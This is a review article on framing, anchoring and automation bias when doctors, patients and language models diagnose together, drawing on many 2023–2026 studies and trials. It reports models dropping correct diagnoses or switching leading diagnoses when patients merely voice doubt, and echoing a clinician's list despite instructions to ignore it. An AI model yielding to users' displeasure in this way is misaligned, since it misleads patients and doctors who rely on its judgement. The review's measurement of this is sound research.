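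On average, the models adopted the disease the patient named in 23.2% of conversations. This rose to 32.1% for a close disease and 43.0% when the patient claimed a rare disease and a history of being dismissed. Gemma 3 27B adopted the invented disease half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

The organ condition can't contribute to the 23.2% because a differential lists diseases, not organs, so nothing on the model's list could match what the patient said. In one example, the patient blames the gallbladder when the case describes an infection of the heart muscle. For this condition, Manoranjan and colleagues could count only how often the leading diagnosis changed. After subtracting the changes that also occurred without any objection, blaming an unrelated organ changed 26.5% of leading diagnoses, slightly more than naming an unrelated disease did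 (22.9%).

This is the closest the experiment comes to organ-specific framing, but Manoranjan and colleagues don't report whether the new diagnoses were diseases of the organ that the patient blamed. Without that information, we can't tell whether the patient steered the model toward that organ or only disrupted its diagnosis.

There is good reason to suspect disruption, because models also changed their diagnoses when patients named no disease. In one comparison condition, the patient only expressed doubt, with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. Of the four characters, only the one claiming a rare disease changed it more often. When the patient accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions, it changed in about 16%.

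A likely explanation is that when a patient names a disease, the model can check it against the case, reject it, and keep its own diagnosis. When a patient only objects, the model has nothing to check, so offering a different diagnosis is the easiest way to satisfy them. People probably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, so a small loss of confidence might be reasonable, but switching to a new leading diagnosis in most conversations is not.

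| Leading diagnosis changed after | Practical questions | Insistence on a close disease | Doubt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 41.5% | 63.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.7% | 48.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% | 79.2% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Counting only how often a model adopts the suggested disease therefore understates the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the close disease in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. On the exam cases, this kind of insistence lowered every model's accuracy, with drops ranging from 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 31.9 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 60.3% to 48.9%.

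The models also dropped correct diagnoses when the patient was insisting on those same diagnoses. Every model dropped more than a fifth of the correct diagnoses it had started with. The scripts made the patient object no matter what the model had listed, so a patient could reject a diagnosis and insist on it in the same conversation. This is partly a flaw in the experiment, but it also suggests that the models were reacting to the patient's displeasure as much as to the patient's belief.

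### Patients who tell the story their own way

Real patients may simply dwell on the symptoms that fit the disease they have in mind, without arguing for it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 medical exam questions and six models from 2024. GPT-4o mini played the patient. In the biased version, it adopted the most tempting wrong answer, emphasized whatever supported it and downplayed the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose one of the exam question's four answers.

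Accuracy fell by 7.0 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ended at 25.0%, no better than guessing. The researchers also calculated how many of the errors followed the patient:

Bias-influenced error proportion = errors matching the patient's belief ÷ all errors

Random errors among three wrong answers would give 33%. The models' figures ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the biased patient told the story differently, this experiment can't separate agreement with the patient from the effect of a slanted history. Manoranjan's design can separate the two because it kept the history fixed.

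Zuo and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the models' output less random didn't help. Telling a model to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Telling it to consider all relevant medical aspects worked more reliably, raising accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points in every model. In a roughly similar way, warnings about bias have helped doctors less than a list of diseases to consider.

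The most effective remedy was to pass the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, which then chose the answer. With the biased patient, this raised accuracy by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the models and lowered it by 1.0 for GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues describe some of these gains as recovering more than 100% of the accuracy lost to bias. That is possible only because o1-mini was also more accurate with an unbiased patient, so part of the gain has nothing to do with bias. A fairer measure is how much accuracy each arrangement still loses when the patient is biased, which their results allow:

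| Model talking to the patient | Points lost when it also diagnoses | Points lost when o1-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 |

The second model roughly halved the loss for the weaker models but did little for Gemini 1.5 Pro and made GPT-4o more vulnerable. When o1-mini conducted the whole conversation itself, it lost only 2.1 points and was right 85.1% of the time with the biased patient, better than any of the pairs. A second reader can't easily correct a history that the patient's belief has already shaped. Similarly, in Leblanc's experiments, a rival diagnosis introduced late barely changed the signs people reported. Zuo and colleagues prefer the pair because o1-mini was slow, expensive and less fluent with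 patients, but those drawbacks matter less now that leading chat models can do their own reasoning.

### Reassurance from friends and relatives

Patients often repeat what someone else told them. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remarks affect how urgently an AI tells people to seek care. They ran 60 vignettes, in 16 versions each, through OpenAI's consumer health feature ChatGPT Health in January 2026, days after its launch. Half of the versions included a remark that played down the symptoms, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or in some cases one that raised a false alarm.

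In borderline cases, where physicians considered two levels of urgency acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 answers without a remark and 32 of 240 with one (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Thirty of the 32 shifted recommendations were still acceptable. Only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, although the abstract emphasizes these.

The remarks did no detectable harm in clear cases. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system recommended too little urgency in 17.9% of answers about clearly urgent cases without a remark and 13.4% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. A friend's opinion seems to have mattered only in ambiguous cases, which is probably also where a specialist role matters most.

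The study became better known for another result, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That figure covers only two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors came from one of them, an asthma attack. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, partly support this objection. They tested six other models on the same emergencies, without the friends' remarks. In the original format, which required a single-letter answer, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. All of these errors were advice to seek care the same day,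 which the scoring counted as less than an emergency.

A smaller test used all 16 versions of two emergency cases, including those with a friend's remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only half of its answers, and its answers varied most when the prompt included a remark. Two leading models from about the same time can therefore respond very differently to a friend's opinion.

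### How far newer models resist

Newer models are mostly better at resisting misleading input from users. In Lopez's experiment, the two models from 2024 lost the most accuracy when given misleading reasoning, while the best models from late 2025 lost almost none. Reasoning before answering reduced the loss in GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Medical training can also help. MedGemma changed its diagnosis much less often than Gemma 3, the general model it is based on.

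The type of test can matter as much as the model. GPT-4o lost 8.5 points in Zuo's simulated consultations and 29.8 in Lopez's cases. The drop was probably smaller in Zuo's test because the correct answer was always among the four options, whereas in Lopez's cases GPT-4o had to produce the diagnosis itself after reading a doctor's list that omitted it. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably underestimate how much a doctor's list can narrow a model's differential.

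Resistance also has a drawback, since GPT-5 with reasoning kept most of its wrong diagnoses when a clinician argued for the right one. The newest models still changed their diagnoses when a patient simply expressed doubt. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, but it changed its leading diagnosis in almost half of the conversations in which the patient offered no alternative. Manoranjan and colleagues turned reasoning off, so these models may do better in ordinary use, but Lopez's results suggest they might also become harder to correct.

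Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors who use the more compliant models ask for an independent differential before typing in their own. This seems sensible with any model, because it takes almost no effort and the doctor can still argue afterwards. Asking first doesn't help if the model has already read another doctor's diagnosis in the patient's records.

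## Trials and clinical use of AI assistance

A language model can produce an excellent list of possible diagnoses without helping the patient, because the doctor may not read it, or may reject correct suggestions or accept wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to test doctors and assistants together to find out whether the assistant improves diagnosis. Most of these trials count errors of every kind, so they provide only indirect evidence about framing and premature closure.

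### Doctors with and without a model

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google, and had an hour for up to six vignettes about real patients. For each patient, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

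The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined, and the gap between that score and the 76% for doctors using GPT-4 still needs explaining. The 2-point difference is weak evidence about doctors and models today, because newer models have replaced GPT-4 and 16% of these doctors had never used a language model.

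The scoring explains some of GPT-4's lead over the doctors. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, and most of the rest rewarded listing plausible diagnoses and findings, which a model does thoroughly and a hurried doctor may not. GPT-4's 92% score is therefore not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. The answer sheet also required every doctor to list alternatives and contrary evidence, much like the deliberate reflection that Mamede's group teaches. This may have protected both groups against premature closure, but the trial did not measure it.

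The rest of the gap must come from how the doctors used GPT-4. For a single diagnosis, the effect of an assistant works out as:

Gain in accuracy = M × a − D × b

Suppose that only the model would get the diagnosis right in 20% of cases, and only the doctor would in 5%. A doctor who switches to the model's answer in 30% of these disagreements, regardless of who is right, gains 4.5 percentage points in accuracy. A doctor who always switches gains 15 points, despite also adopting every one of the model's mistakes. Automation bias can therefore raise average accuracy when the model is much better than the doctor. To do better than always switching, the doctor has to tell good advice from bad.

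Later trials were more encouraging. In a second trial by Goh's group, on decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, according to the overview in *AI Consilium* (2026). *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, completed by 58 doctors who had been trained in AI. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

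The training may have helped, but both groups received it, so the trial can't show how much. The Pakistani doctors also had far more room to improve than the Americans, who scored 74% unaided. *AI Consilium* cites meta-analyses in which doctors using models did better than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis, but it warns of publication bias, since unsuccessful trials are less likely to be published.

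### Whether the doctor or the model should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting an AI before and after writing an analysis, using the same cases and scoring as Goh's first trial. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 27 American physicians read a customized GPT-4's analysis before writing their own. Another 43 wrote their answers first and then pasted them into the system with the case. In both groups, the system could also compare the two analyses, point out disagreements and criticize each diagnosis.

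| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Doctors using the model scored higher than those using conventional resources in both orders, but the 3-point gap between the orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's first answers, so that group's rise to 82% includes any benefit of looking at the case again. The older trials of diagnostic software had the same problem.

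The model mainly reduced the number of very low scores. That would make sense if it mostly helped doctors who had missed the diagnosis altogether, but the scores can't show whether those doctors had settled on a diagnosis too early or didn't know the disease. In the doctor-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor read the model's analysis but fell in 12.

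Everett and colleagues measured the model's anchoring more directly. They took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the model's list of five diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. It included all three in 48% of cases when the model had read the doctor's answers, despite instructions to ignore them, and in 3% when it had not. Lopez and colleagues later measured this unacknowledged repetition in a larger experiment.

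Everett and colleagues only suspect that doctors anchored on the model's diagnoses, and there is little sign of it in their figures. Doctors in the model-first group saw the model's five diagnoses before writing down three, but all three were on the model's list in only one of the 29 cases. Unless the researchers matched diagnoses very strictly, these doctors were not simply copying the model.

A doctor who makes a diagnosis before consulting the model forms it independently, but entering that diagnosis into the model may make the model's answer less independent. The obvious solution is to record both answers before sharing either. Everett and colleagues didn't test this approach, but Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration of it before buying a diagnostic tool.

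Writing down an answer first may not be enough to protect doctors from an AI's errors. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became progressively less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall.

Another option is an assistant that asks questions instead of giving answers. In a Chinese experiment that Bihorac also describes, one AI gave medical students answers on request and another only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access, 24.6% of students who had started with the questioning AI correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The test used a single case, and the analysis left out more than a fifth of the students. The experiment also measured what students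 had learned, not how well they diagnosed while using the AI.

### Harm from wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch errors planted in a model's advice. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. Each doctor diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

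One vignette described a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice named amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electromyogram. A doctor who checked the advice against the case could have noticed that the vignette included no such test.

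Doctors who had access to AI advice that was flawed in three of six vignettes scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If they scored 84.9% on the three vignettes with sound advice, they must have averaged about 62% on the three with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

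The comparison group received correct advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong answers with the lost benefit of right ones. Doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial averaged 42.6% without a model. Advice that was wrong half the time may therefore have been better than none, although the two trials involved different doctors and possibly different cases. Every doctor in the later trial took the course, so we can't tell from it whether training made them harder to mislead.

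This comes fairly close to testing diagnostic framing, because a confident suggestion changed the diagnosis doctors gave. It does not show whether they stopped considering alternatives or weighed them and chose wrongly.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) compared clinicians' performance when given wrong AI advice with their unaided performance. The advice came from an image model that read chest X-rays, rather than from a language model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations of the AI's predictions.

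Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above baseline when they saw sound predictions with explanations, and fell 11.3 points when the predictions were systematically biased. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. With the biased models, these were sometimes plainly irrelevant; the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Even so, the explanations recovered little of the lost accuracy.

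The biased prediction worked much like the words "heart failure" in a triage note about a breathless patient. But Jabbour and colleagues assessed only three diagnoses, so their experiment can't show whether a wrong prediction keeps clinicians from considering a fourth, such as pulmonary embolism.

Radiologists have shown an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

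| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, as expected if knowledge protects people from misleading cues, but even very experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy. These figures show how much a trusted source can mislead experts. Because the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, the figures can't be used to estimate how often a working product would mislead them.

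### Anchoring on a machine's estimate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the degree of anchoring. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates in view. On each occasion, they had a time limit for half of the images.

The AI improved accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the estimates made with it, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The chance that a given piece of wrong advice would mislead an expert who had been right was higher than 7%, because that figure is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. A time limit made these reversals more severe but not more common. Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

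Researchers often measure this kind of influence by the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI's figure is 50% and the final answer is 40%, the weight given to the AI is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. They call this a moderate anchoring effect. But they acknowledge that giving good independent advice about half the weight is usually sensible, so this result alone is not evidence of bias. The greater weight that experts gave the AI under time pressure is more suspicious, because the AI was no more accurate when they were rushed.

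The experiment is better evidence about anchoring in general than about premature closure, because an expert can compromise on a percentage estimate but often cannot compromise between two diagnoses.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's prediction on display. The prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those, though some would have made that mistake anyway. By comparison, pathologists got 477 diagnoses right with the AI that they got wrong without it.

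The published counts also imply 366 cases in which the AI was right and the pathologist was wrong. With a model this accurate, rejecting good advice led to almost four times as many errors as matching bad advice. That ratio would be different for a less accurate model, or for one that had been given the doctor's mistaken diagnosis. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the same mix of benefit and harm from language models.

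### Members of the public

Patients find it harder than doctors do to get good answers from a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested 1,298 people in Britain on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, or whatever source they would normally use.

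On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group. The gap between the models alone and people using them is much larger than in Goh's first trial, probably because patients don't know which details matter and leave some out. A model can't easily make up for those missing details without follow-up questions.

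In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This resembles a framing effect, but the advice may also have differed by chance. The study measured overall error and did not vary the wording systematically.

### Routine use in Kenyan clinics

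Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an assistant called AI Consult on real patients. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see most patients there without a doctor. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the software sends it to GPT-4o and shows a red alert if the model finds something seriously wrong. The officer doesn't have to ask for help, whereas doctors using older diagnostic software did.

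Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, studied about 40,000 visits to Penda Health clinics. Clinical officers with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

In a later trial of patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence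 interval (0.55 to 1.08) is also consistent with no effect. The likely range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the officer had the tool (odds ratio 1.74, confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). They also rated those notes more complete, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better justified. The trial found no improvement in diagnosing specific conditions. Officers diagnosed acute malnutrition in 38% of the young children they assessed for it with the tool and 36% without it, and they were no more likely to make a new diagnosis of high blood pressure. Even if the tool improved diagnoses, this may not have changed the outcome within two weeks, because most primary care patients recover anyway.

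The officers did not seem to trust the model too much. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Since so few alerts were unsafe, in most of those cases the officer must have failed to act fully on good advice. The experiments with planted errors found the opposite, perhaps because those errors were common and the participants did not have many patients waiting.

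Neither Kenyan study measured framing or premature closure. Michigan Public (2026) reports one case in which the tool may have prevented a missed diagnosis. An officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and, after the tool checked her work, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. To find out how common such cases are, researchers could use the clinics' records to count how often officers changed a diagnosis after an alert and how often the new diagnosis was right.

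The tool also has a weakness in such cases because it reads only what the officer has entered, and an officer who has settled on malaria may not record a finding that suggests another diagnosis. GPT-4o was among the models that Lopez and colleagues found most likely to repeat a clinician's list. Penda instructs the tool to check the officer's work, which might make it more critical, but nobody has published a test of this.

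### Whether the errors add up

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper's argument that a doctor's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. The paper appears to be W. Michael Brode's 2026 review. Bihorac reports that Brode advises doctors to form an assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that step into their software.

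A doctor who favours heart failure is likely to describe the patient in a way that fits it. The model reads that description, perhaps with the diagnosis attached, and includes heart failure in its answer, and the doctor then takes the agreement as confirmation. There is evidence for each of these stages. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of doctors in each group said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their differential, although many of those recommendations repeated their own.

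A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter whether the model is given the doctor's diagnosis first. Suppose the doctor is wrong in 25% of cases and the model in 15%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.15, or about 4% of cases. If the model is given the doctor's diagnosis first and catches only half of the doctor's errors, both are wrong in 12.5% of cases. The model's average accuracy might look the same, because it would also agree more often when the doctor was right.

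The argument can't be true of diagnosis in general. If errors mostly added up, doctors with a model would do worse than doctors alone, and in most of these trials they did at least as well. It applies best to cases where the doctor has already gone wrong and the model's input includes the doctor's opinion. No trial has reported results for those cases separately, so the average gains could hide harm in the cases where premature closure occurs.

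In *We need a new paradigm to think about generative AI*, an editorial in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Adam Rodman and Laura Zwaan (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate the doctor and the model as a pair instead of judging models by their biases. People usually apply bias labels only after a diagnosis turns out wrong, a problem Zwaan demonstrated in an earlier experiment on hindsight. Experimenters also write vignettes to provoke a particular mistake, so a bias found that way can occur but may be rare or harmless in practice.

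They add that a second opinion doesn't have to be infallible to be useful, since doctors benefit from consulting colleagues who are sometimes wrong. A model's biases might also complement a doctor's. For example, a model might rank diseases by how common they are in the general population, while the doctor knows which ones are common at that clinic. The disagreement could make the doctor think again. Doctors might also scrutinize a visibly imperfect answer more than one that always sounds right.

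Patients depend on how well the doctor and the model diagnose together. In Goh's first trial, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, but doctors who used it gained only 2 points, which nobody could have predicted from the model's score. Researchers still have to test the model itself to learn whether its biases complement the doctor's or duplicate them. If GPT-4o omits the same disease that the doctor omitted, the doctor sees no disagreement that would prompt them to reconsider.

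Trials of doctor-model pairs are also slow. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted their paper in June 2026, by which time newer models had surpassed GPT-4o. Tests on altered cases take days and can at least identify models whose answers are too easily swayed to be worth a trial. A trial could then use cases with a misleading referral label and record the doctor's list of possible diagnoses before and after the model's advice. Counting how often the disease missing from the first list appeared on the second would measure premature closure in the pair, which an overall accuracy score does not.
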